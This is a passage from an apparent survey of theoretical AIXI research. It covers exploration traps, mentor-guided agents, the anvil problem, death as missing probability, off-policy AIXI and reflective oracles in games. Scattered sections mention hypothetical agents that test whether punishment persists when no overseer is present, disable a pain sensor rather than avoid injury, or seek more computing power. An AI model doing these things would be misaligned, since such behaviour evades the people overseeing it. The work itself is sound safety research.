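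| A weakly optimal policy exists (Lattimore and Hutter) | Explores at random | Constant discount factor |
| A strongly optimal policy exists (Cohen and colleagues) | Explores at random | Any with a bounded planning horizon |

With the weights in the second row, an agent of age $t$ puts half of its weight on the next $t$ steps, so it looks further ahead as it ages. To rule out a reward that takes $t$ steps to unlock, it would have to explore for as long as it has already lived. Doing this repeatedly takes up a fixed share of its life, but if it stops, it may miss the reward. Cohen and colleagues suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal, but left the question open.

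No computer program that always takes the same action after the same history can have any of these guarantees. For any such program, some computable environment gives a reward only for actions the program would not take. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification of this argument also rules out strong optimality for programs that can use randomness. Lattimore and Hutter argue that such an environment is about as complex as the program itself, and that the world is not usually so hostile. They also suggest that a program might meet the standard in a smaller but still very large class of environments.

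### A trap behind button B

Asymptotic optimality has a more serious problem than computability. In the original two-button example, trying a worthless B wasted one round. Suppose instead that B is either a prize, which gives a reward of 1 at every press, or a trap, which gives 0 and makes both buttons give 0 forever after a single press. Button A gives 0.5 per press unless the trap has been pressed.

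An agent that never presses B is not asymptotically optimal, because in the prize world it always earns 0.5 when it could earn 1. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press B eventually in that world. The two worlds look the same until the first press, so it also presses B in the trap world. It earns nothing from then on but still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better once in the trap.

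A Bayes-optimal agent that gives the prize a probability of 0.2 never presses B, because pressing B is worth 0.2 and staying with A is worth 0.5. This is sensible if B may be a trap. If B is harmless, the agent is in the same position as one with a dogmatic prior. Pressing A can never reveal whether B is a trap, so the agent has to either rely on its prior, as Bayes optimality requires, or risk everything by testing B, as asymptotic optimality requires.

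### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that this problem applies far beyond the two-button example. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call *No Heaven*, is that no course of action leads to a value approaching 1, the highest possible. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time. The trap world satisfies this assumption because no policy there earns more than 0.5 per round.

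Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent has tried a plan nine times in such a situation. Some computable environment matches the real one until the agent makes a tenth attempt, which brings reward 1 forever. The agent must perform well in that environment too. If it never made the tenth attempt, it would always fall short of the available reward there, because by assumption its actual value stays below 1. So it must make a tenth attempt, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on.

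Some of those plans may be fatal. If a plan destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time, the agent has less than a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance goes to zero as the attempts continue. So, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or the opportunities for destruction eventually disappear. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" if the opportunities disappear. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this way even if No Heaven is false.

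The theorem applies to any event, including harmless ones, and does not depend on how one defines destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when it can no longer destroy itself, and they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to reach that state. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had that ability. The theorem also puts no limit on how long destruction or incapacitation takes, so an asymptotically optimal agent could work safely for a very long time, although its optimality would not guarantee this.

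Given this result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

Most research on learning from reward assumes that agents can recover from every mistake. This assumption makes asymptotic optimality worth much more. Leike proves that if the harm from past mistakes fades over time and the discount function meets some mild conditions, an agent whose expected gap from the optimal value goes to zero also loses almost no reward per step compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. No agent can guarantee this in a world with traps, where some mistakes are permanent. Cohen and colleagues worry that the assumption may have misled researchers, because methods that rely on it can fail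 catastrophically when it is false.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose *Mentee*, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, which might be a person or an existing system that people trust. At each step, Mentee either hands control to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy.

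Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, has two proven guarantees when its planning horizon is bounded and its prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. The probability that it hands over control goes to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. An agent that always deferred would satisfy the second guarantee, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better than the mentor.

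In one experiment, a simplified Mentee acted in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and falling into a trap meant a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of its steps, while BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps.

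The comparison favors Mentee because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were, but it does show that a mentor with no skill at finding rewards can still be useful if it knows what to avoid. The proof does not guarantee that Mentee stays safe when it acts on its own, because Mentee may generalize badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while pursuing reward. The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's ability. If the mentor never presses B, Mentee can satisfy both theorems without ever learning what B does.

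Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor's role to that of parents, who try to make a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring may injure the child but not kill them. By the time the parents step back, the child should be able to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to try. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee for general environments that was stronger than matching a mentor's performance and did not doom the agent.

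## Whether an agent can learn that it is part of its environment

A trap can end an agent's rewards while its program keeps running correctly. An agent inside the world can also lose the computer that runs its program. A robot that drops a heavy object on its own computer stops choosing actions, and AIXI's formula has no term for this loss.

### The anvil problem

The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* credits the objection to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every future step, so it assigns no probability to hypotheses in which an event in the environment changes how the agent computes its actions. No physical computer can run AIXI, so the problem concerns approximations that keep this assumption.

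The formula does not support the word "will" in Yudkowsky's claim. AIXI experiments only when it expects to gain reward, and any learner may do something fatal before it has learned of the danger. AIXI's particular weakness is that it cannot conclude that what destroys a similar machine could destroy it too. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) points out that a person who sees others die or suffer brain damage can conclude that the same could happen to them, because their brains are alike. AIXI might watch an anvil crush an identical robot and learn how crushed robots behave, but it could not apply this to its own calculation. Even with a sensor that reads its computer's transistors, AIXI would learn to predict the readings but still assume that its next action will follow from an intact memory.

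AIXI can represent several other consequences of the anvil:

| Consequence | Whether AIXI's hypotheses include it |
|---|---|
| The camera goes dark and the reward stays at 0 | Yes, as an ordinary series of percepts |
| The chosen actions no longer move the arm | Yes, because an environment can ignore actions |
| Percepts stop arriving | Yes, through probability that goes missing |
| AIXI's own calculation stops or goes wrong | No |

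Any of the first three would be reason enough to leave the anvil alone, if AIXI considered it likely.

### Death as missing probability

Bensinger doubts that AIXI would ever strongly expect its percepts to stop, because they have always continued so far and a program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one without it. He compares AIXI to someone who has burned and cut themselves in strange ways while making toast, and must now estimate the chance that the universe will end if they try again.

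But a program can also stop producing percepts without a special rule, by starting a calculation that never outputs another one. The universal prior already includes such programs, because no general method can find and remove them. Each one adds its weight to the probability of the percepts it produces and adds nothing afterward. AIXI might therefore give probability 0.6 to a bright image and 0.3 to a dark one, without assigning the remaining 0.1 to any percept. A *semimeasure* is a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1.

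Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After history $h$ and action $a$, environment $\nu$ gives death the probability

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum covers every possible percept $e$. A policy chooses its next action only after a percept arrives, so if none arrives, the interaction is over.

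They prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives reward 0 forever, even if its designer never chose that value for death. The agent's value formula multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, so missing probability adds nothing to the total.

The hidden zero makes the agent sensitive to a change that normally has no effect. Suppose it knows that staying where it is gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and that jumping off a cliff ends the interaction:

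| | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.5 | 0 | Stay |
| 1 subtracted from every reward | −0.5 | 0 | Jump |

Subtracting 1 from every reward usually lowers the value of all policies equally, so their ranking doesn't change. Here it lowers only the value of staying alive, because death still has a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks certain death. To keep the original ranking, the designer would have to add an explicit death state with a reward of −1.

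Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability has to mean death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A hypothesis may stop making predictions because it has nothing to predict, in which case the missing 0.1 represents ignorance and could belong to any continuation. One way to act under such ignorance is to use the *Choquet integral*, which here counts missing probability as if the worst possible continuation followed.

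With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, so both interpretations give the same values. After the subtraction, the worst continuation is −1 forever. Jumping is then worth −1, staying is worth −0.5, and the agent stays. The suicidal behavior therefore comes from interpreting silence as a state worth 0, and a designer can choose a different interpretation.

With the usual nonnegative rewards, AIXI can also weigh a risk of death against a gain. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action always pays 1, while another pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before each payment. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the dangerous one is worth

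$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

so the agent prefers safety. But this calculation assumes that the agent knows the risk.

### How survival misleads

An agent that has to learn the risk gets misleading evidence. Imagine two environments with the same percepts, except that in one of them the agent dies with probability 0.1 at each step. If AIXI initially considers both equally likely and is still alive after 50 steps, the odds in favor of the safe environment are

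$$\frac{1}{0.9^{50}}\approx 194$$

to 1. Only the agent's death would count in favor of the dangerous environment, and a dead agent cannot learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero as it survives, even in a computable environment where the true chance does not.

This affects only the risks that the agent takes. An agent that never goes over the cliff learns nothing about the fall, just as the agent that never presses button B learns nothing about what the button does. AIXI becomes certain that the course of action it follows is safe, without concluding that it could survive any other.

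AIXI can therefore believe that a falling anvil would kill it, but it can never learn this from its own survival. It has to get the belief from its prior or from experience with related dangers. When it escapes a danger without perceiving any sign of it, it becomes more confident that it will survive, so its teachers need to give it warnings it can perceive.

### Pain and careful training

Bensinger tests this remedy in a dialogue between himself and a fictional defender of AIXI. The defender cites Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and control its reward. As AIXI lifts the anvil above its head, the person lowers the reward a little. AIXI then learns to avoid the movement without having to understand death. Engineers could also make small, safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so AIXI can see its right arm slow down.

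Bensinger raises three objections:

- AIXI learns what its teachers consider dangerous. If it expects them to overlook an unfamiliar threat, it has no reason to avoid that threat.
- Mild punishments may not outweigh a large reward that AIXI suspects lies at the bottom of a cliff. A punishment big enough to rule out the jump might have to equal all the reward AIXI could still earn, and fear of it could then dominate everything AIXI does.
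- AIXI will notice that a hand moves toward the punishment button before each punishment. It may then test whether the cliff is still unpleasant when nobody is there, and it will find that it is not.

Automatic pain sensors answer the last objection, because the robot carries them everywhere. Nobody has to explain to AIXI what its body is. It can receive the signals before it understands their cause and gradually learn which events bring them on. Sensors help less with the other two objections. A robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work close to cliff edges, and a pain sensor gives no useful warning of a fall until it is too late. An agent that maximizes reward may also find it easier to disable the sensor than to avoid the injury.

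Both sides appeal to human experience. People did well enough while believing in a separate soul, but people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves severely. A parent who read the dialogue remarked that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago without supervision. Bensinger agreed that the right design is not enough without experience, and said the key question is whether AIXI ever "grows up" into a consistently rational agent.

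The exchange suggests that pain can keep an agent away from familiar dangers, much as it protects a child who knows nothing about brains. But the agent cannot learn from pain that an unfamiliar kind of damage would make its decisions go wrong. To work that out, it needs hypotheses that connect physical events with its actions.

### Joint AIXI

In their work on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, an agent that applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Its hypotheses are programs that generate both, so they include worlds in which an anvil changes the agent's later actions.

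To evaluate an action, joint AIXI asks which percepts would follow if that action came next in the sequence. The action itself becomes evidence about which program is producing the sequence. After history $h$ and action $a$, hypothesis $\nu$ has the weight

$$w_\nu(ha)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{\sum_{\nu'}w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(ha)}$$

where $w_\nu$ is its prior weight and $\nu(ha)$ is the probability it gives to all the actions and percepts up to that point. Say that two programs explain the past equally well, but one gives the next press of button A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Pressing A makes the first program nine times as likely as the second. In ordinary AIXI, the agent's choice of action would leave the odds unchanged.

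Joint AIXI, like ordinary AIXI, lies outside its own hypothesis class, so no hypothesis in that class is true of the whole sequence. The convergence theorem for Bayesian prediction therefore does not apply, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Their test is an environment that copies the agent's action, so that action 0 brings percept 0 and action 1 brings percept 1. The pattern is easy for a person to see, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) had proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percept keeps dropping below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

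Missing probability causes the failure. Lattimore and colleagues construct a string on which the predictor runs out of expectations:

1. Choose a number $n$ and run a program that gradually calculates the predictor's probabilities.
2. Whenever the program finds that one possible next bit would give the string a probability above $2^{-n}$, it adds the opposite bit.
3. Each addition rules out at least $2^{-n}$ of the predictor's probability, so the program can add only finitely many bits. After the last one, it searches forever.
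4. At that point, the two possible continuations together have a probability of at most $2\times 2^{-n}$. The string itself has a far higher probability, because a short program that contains only $n$ and these instructions produces it.

When $n$ is large, nearly all of the string's probability comes from programs that have stopped producing output. Writing every bit twice turns the string into a history of the copying environment, and a fixed share of the probability is still missing at the last step of that history. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together so that the problem recurs forever.

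In the long run, the predictor assigns almost no probability to the wrong percept. If missing probability meant death, joint AIXI would keep predicting its own death in a world where percepts never stop. This example therefore favors interpreting the missing probability as ignorance.

A simple remedy for this failure is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the correct percept has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.001, rescaling raises the probability of the correct one to about 0.997. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled predictor eventually learns every computable pattern of this kind, however an adversary chooses the rest of the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that, with rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions occur. It is not known whether this also holds in environments that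 involve chance, and they doubt that it does.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that this learning can be slow. In the copying environment, the rescaled predictor's error probabilities go to zero, but their sum can be infinite, as it is for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as inputs and does not have to predict them. For a deterministic pattern with a $K$-bit program, its errors add up to at most about $0.69K$, whatever the actions. An agent that also has to predict its actions loses this guarantee. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also think that the failure without rescaling affects only some universal predictors.

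An infinite sum means that the predictor can be almost certain that the next percept will copy the action, and also certain that the copying will eventually fail. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that sequences with this effect have probability zero under every computable source of data, so an agent that followed a program or tossed coins would practically never produce one. Joint AIXI's actions do not come from a computable source, and nobody has shown whether it would produce such sequences. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well under its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the worst-case assumption by using a hypothesis class large enough to contain the agent.

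Even perfect prediction of percepts would not fully solve the anvil problem for joint AIXI. Its hypotheses may include one in which the anvil makes all its later actions random. But when it plans, it calculates the reward it would get if it took the best later actions, and under that hypothesis the reward is the same as before. This calculation leaves out that a damaged agent would probably not take those actions. Self-AIXI, a related agent, instead plans one step ahead and relies on a prediction of its later behavior.

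### Recomputing the intended actions

Wyeth has proposed another version of AIXI, which learns about damage by comparing what it would have done with what happened. The proposal concerns histories that contain an action AIXI would not have chosen. Defining AIXI as the best policy does not determine how it should act after such a history, because the best policy never produces one by itself.

The usual answer is to accept the history and plan the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The new player learns nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes. Likewise, if an electrode in AIXI's hardware changes an action, AIXI treats the changed action as the one it chose and learns nothing about the electrode.

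*Off-policy AIXI* ignores the record of its past actions. It uses only its percepts to work out, from the first step on, what it would have done:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\cdots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ are the percepts the agent received. The agent then plans as if its actions had been $a^*_1, a^*_2$ and so on. This takes more computation, but a program can still approximate the result in the limit.

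Consider a robot that sees its own arm in a mirror. A magnet near its computer makes it press the wrong button:

| Magnet | AIXI's choice | Button the arm presses | Usual history | Recomputed history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | A | A | Chose A, saw A | Chose A, saw A |
| Near | A | B | Chose B, saw B | Chose A, saw B |

The arm always moves as commanded in the usual history, but the recomputed history shows that it fails to do so when the magnet is near. AIXI can learn this pattern as it learns any other regularity.

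Wyeth proves a theorem about such corrupted actions. Let $\mu$ be the environment and $f$ a rule that gives the probability of each actual action for every intended one. The rule may also depend on the past. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the intended action, changes it according to $f$, and then responds as $\mu$ would. Then

$$V_\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}$$

where $f\circ\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ is off-policy AIXI with its actions corrupted by $f$. It earns exactly as much on average as an undamaged AIXI in a world where the interference is one of the rules. For example, if button A pays 0.5, button B pays nothing, and a magnet switches the buttons one time in five, an agent that always intends to press A earns 0.4 per round. So does an undamaged agent whose machine switches the buttons one time in five.

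If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. Wyeth concludes that off-policy AIXI handles computable corruption optimally. "Optimally" is meant in AIXI's own sense here, so it still depends on the prior.

To avoid the anvil, the agent needs preparation before it gets powerful motors. Engineers would show it how the outside world works and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. Because the tampering follows the laws of physics, hypotheses that extend those laws to the agent's hardware become simpler than hypotheses that treat each malfunction separately. The simpler hypotheses imply that crushing the computer would cause permanent interference, perhaps with reward 0 forever. Each malfunction gives the agent evidence it can observe, unlike a near-fatal event it doesn't notice, so experience can make it more cautious. This preparation could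 also help the robot that keeps returning to radioactive rooms learn that its plans go wrong there.

The argument assumes that someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI. It also relies on the engineers to choose tampering that is harmless but informative, and on the agent to generalize from it correctly, neither of which the theorem guarantees. Some damage also falls outside the hypothesis class. For example, if a fault gave AIXI false memories but left its reasoning intact, it would take the actions AIXI would choose given a history that never happened, and in general no program can compute those actions.

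Off-policy AIXI still cannot believe that its choices depend on its hardware. It learns only that something interferes with them. Wyeth suspects that the agent could not discover that it is part of the world just by observing that computers exist, but he is unsure whether this would cause any practical failure.

A real machine would also have to approximate the recomputation. After gaining computing power, it might judge that many of its earlier actions were mistakes and attribute them to interference. It could then conclude that more computing power reduces interference and try to get more of it. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this would happen, because the approximations may not converge steadily.

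## Whether an agent can predict other agents as powerful as itself

AIXI can learn the rule by which a magnet disturbs its hardware, because a program can simulate that rule. But Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. Two AIXIs in the same room therefore have no correct hypothesis about each other, however long they observe.

Giving both agents more computing power does not help. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why with the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, each with unlimited computing power and the other's source code. If the first player is going to show heads, the second can work this out and show tails. The first can work that out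 too, and would do better to switch to tails. Every pair of choices leaves one player with a reason to switch. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop. It would let a player predict ordinary programs. But it does not work on programs that use a halting oracle themselves, so two players who each have one still cannot predict each other.

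### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty when they tried to explain how players learn to play well against each other. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs, and begin with beliefs about each other's policies. If each player gives some probability to the policies the others actually follow, Bayesian updating eventually makes its predictions accurate, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

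A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow. This is hard to satisfy because each player chooses the best response to its own beliefs, and that response may be a policy the others gave zero probability. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies of players whose beliefs give positive probability to every policy in the class.

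A small class of policies can satisfy the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any single round by defecting. One such class contains only the policies that cooperate until some round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent from this class will cooperate until it thinks the opponent is likely to defect soon, and will then defect forever, so its own policy is also in the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that if the class also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it.

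### Two impossibility results

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that larger classes run into a general obstacle. He later strengthened the result, and Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, states it as a conflict between three conditions:

- **Learnability:** players learn to predict each other whenever both follow policies from the class.
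- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, or nearly a best response, within the class.
- **Diversity:** if the class contains a policy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same policy with the actions swapped.

Matching pennies shows why playing optimally conflicts with learning to predict a diverse class of opponents. If the first player's policy never acts at random, a second player could run the same policy and always show the other side of the coin. The first player would then lose every round, although tossing a coin would win half of them. If the first player learned to predict this opponent, it would see that its own policy was a mistake. Its policy can therefore be optimal only if its beliefs prevent it from learning to predict such an opponent. But the opponent's policy is a trivial variation on the first player's, so a diverse class of policies contains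 both.

Randomizing does not remove the problem. If a randomizing policy is optimal, so is any deterministic policy that always picks one of the actions the first policy might take. Nachbar's diversity condition ensures that the class contains such a policy, and the argument applies to it.

The 1997 theorem covers discounted repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. It generally requires impatient players, but Nachbar shows that it holds for any degree of patience in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) replies that players need to learn only optimal play, not every policy in the class. Under this weaker requirement, learning and optimality are compatible in some games, including those where players do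 best by coordinating.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, but assume nothing about the players' prior beliefs or how they learn. Suppose that the second player in matching pennies values a win with heads at 1, a win with tails at 1.02, and a loss at 0. She is willing to randomize only if she thinks the first player will show heads with probability exactly $1/2.02$, or about 0.495. At 0.494 or 0.496, she strictly prefers one side of the coin.

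After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the second player could have arrived at only finitely many predictions. If her payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game starts, the probability that one of those predictions makes her exactly indifferent between heads and tails is zero. The same is true of the first player, so both choose heads or tails without randomizing. If each could predict the other's choice, the player about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

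This argument assumes that players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young prove that the conclusion also holds for players who plan ahead. In their theorem, two perfectly rational players play a zero-sum game in which, at every equilibrium, each player takes every action with positive probability. The players discount the future, know their own payoffs and learn only from observed actions. If the random changes to the payoffs are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

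### How a reflective oracle works

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoid the endless regress with a device that can answer questions about its own users. A question to a reflective oracle has three parts: a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle has to follow two rules:

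$$P(T\text{ outputs }1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{yes}\qquad\qquad P(T\text{ outputs }0)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{no}$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. This happens when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$, and it can also happen when the program might run forever without an output. Suppose that a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops:

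| Value of $p$ | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | Either, possibly at random |
| Above 0.8 | No |

The rules have to survive a program designed to break them. Let program $M$ ask the oracle whether $M$ itself outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite: output 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle says yes. $M$ then outputs 1 with probability $1-r$, which leaves three cases:

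1. If $r$ is less than one half, $M$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always say yes, so $r$ would be 1.
2. If $r$ is greater than one half, $M$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always say no, so $r$ would be 0.
3. If $r$ is exactly one half, so is the probability that $M$ outputs 1. Neither rule applies, and the oracle may toss a fair coin.

Only the third case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer yes to this question with probability one half. If the question uses 0.7 instead, then by the same reasoning the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.3, and $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

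Infinitely many programs may query the oracle about one another, so a consistent answer to one query does not guarantee that all the answers are consistent together. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one oracle satisfies the rules for every query. A program can use such an oracle to estimate another program's probabilities without running it. It first checks whether a probability is above one half, then compares it with one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval about a thousandth wide.

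### From answers to equilibrium

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. If the actions have values $v_1$ and $v_0$ between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{v_1-v_0+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds one half. With button B worth 1 and button A worth 0.5, the probability is 0.75, so the oracle says yes and the agent presses B. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, and either choice is optimal.

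In matching pennies, the value of each action depends on the other player, who consults the same oracle. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability $q$. For the first player, heads is worth $q$ and tails is worth $1-q$, so its program outputs 1 with probability $q$. If $q$ were more than one half, the first player would always show heads. The second would then always show tails, which makes $q$ zero. If $q$ were less than one half, the same reasoning would make $q$ one. The only consistent value is one half, as in the Nash equilibrium.

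Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every finite game where all the players choose in this way, their policies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions obey the rules. The agents do not need a list of the other players, because a hypothesis can represent an opponent like any other part of the environment. But the method requires a model of what would follow from each action, so it does not resolve the five-and-ten problem.

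### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) extends the method to agents that learn. Their hypotheses are programs that can toss coins and query a reflective oracle. Some of these programs may never produce a next symbol, which is the source of the missing probability in ordinary AIXI. The oracle's answers divide this probability between the symbols 0 and 1. If the oracle switches from yes to no at 0.6 for the program in the table above, the completed hypothesis assigns probability 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0.

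A predictor that averages over the completed hypotheses can run on a machine with the oracle, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. Suppose an environment always produces the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. An ordinary deterministic predictor would be wrong every time. The reflective predictor learns to assign each bit a probability of one half, which is correct because the oracle's random answers then make the environment unpredictable.

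Reflective AIXI plans with the same kind of hypotheses. Its hypothesis class includes worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### Approximating the oracle

The original existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe a search that finds one in the limit:

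1. List all possible questions in some order.
2. At level $k$, guess the answers to the first $k$ questions. Each guess is a probability of saying yes, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the programs in those questions for $k$ steps using the guesses. Reject the guesses if they already break a rule.
4. Refine the surviving guesses at level $k+1$. If no refinement survives, go back and try different guesses.

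Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path through the search never fails. Each level has only finitely many possible guesses, so the search returns to it only finitely often and the answers eventually settle. Some reflective oracles are therefore limit-computable, and so are the policies of agents that use them. Ordinary AIXI is not limit-computable for some reference computers. A reflective oracle can be easier to compute than a halting oracle because its random answers do not reveal whether a program stops.

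Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also prove that the class solves the grain-of-truth problem. The class contains every computable policy and a Bayes-optimal policy for every lower semicomputable prior over the reflective environments. A Bayesian agent can therefore face other Bayesian agents of equal power and still have a grain of truth.

### Which agents reach an equilibrium

Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent may never collect the information it needs to play well. For example, two reflective Bayesian agents might play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first has a dogmatic prior in favor of repeating "heads, heads, tails", and the second has one in favor of always showing heads. Each expects zero reward forever if it deviates. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, so neither deviates. The second never tries showing the opposite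 of the first agent's next coin, which would win it every round.

Thompson sampling, which keeps testing its hypotheses, avoids this failure. In every computable environment with several such agents, the probability that a given agent's policy is within any chosen margin of a best response goes to 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call this convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The result has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because if the agents' experiments have led all of them into a trap, every policy is a best response and they are formally in equilibrium.

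The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian agents who know the game, but it did not construct the necessary class of policies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs this class and shows that it contains a policy that gives some weight to every policy in the class. A player can therefore use that policy as a model of any unknown opponent, and a player that does so has a best response within the class. The 2024 paper also shows that players need not know that their opponents are Bayesian, and it extends the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number.

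| Agents | What they know at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The game and all policies | Policies that form an exact equilibrium exist |
| Bayes-optimal | The repeated game | Play approaches an approximate equilibrium |
| Bayes-optimal | Neither the game nor the policies | May never reach an equilibrium |
| Thompson sampling | Neither the game nor the policies | Converge to an approximate equilibrium |

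The second result is surprising because a Bayesian player never has to randomize, yet in matching pennies, two Bayesian players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the method to Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own later behavior instead of planning it. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the class of policies the agent considers includes its own policy, but gave no example of such a class. The class of reflective policies is an example.

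### Why the impossibility results do not apply

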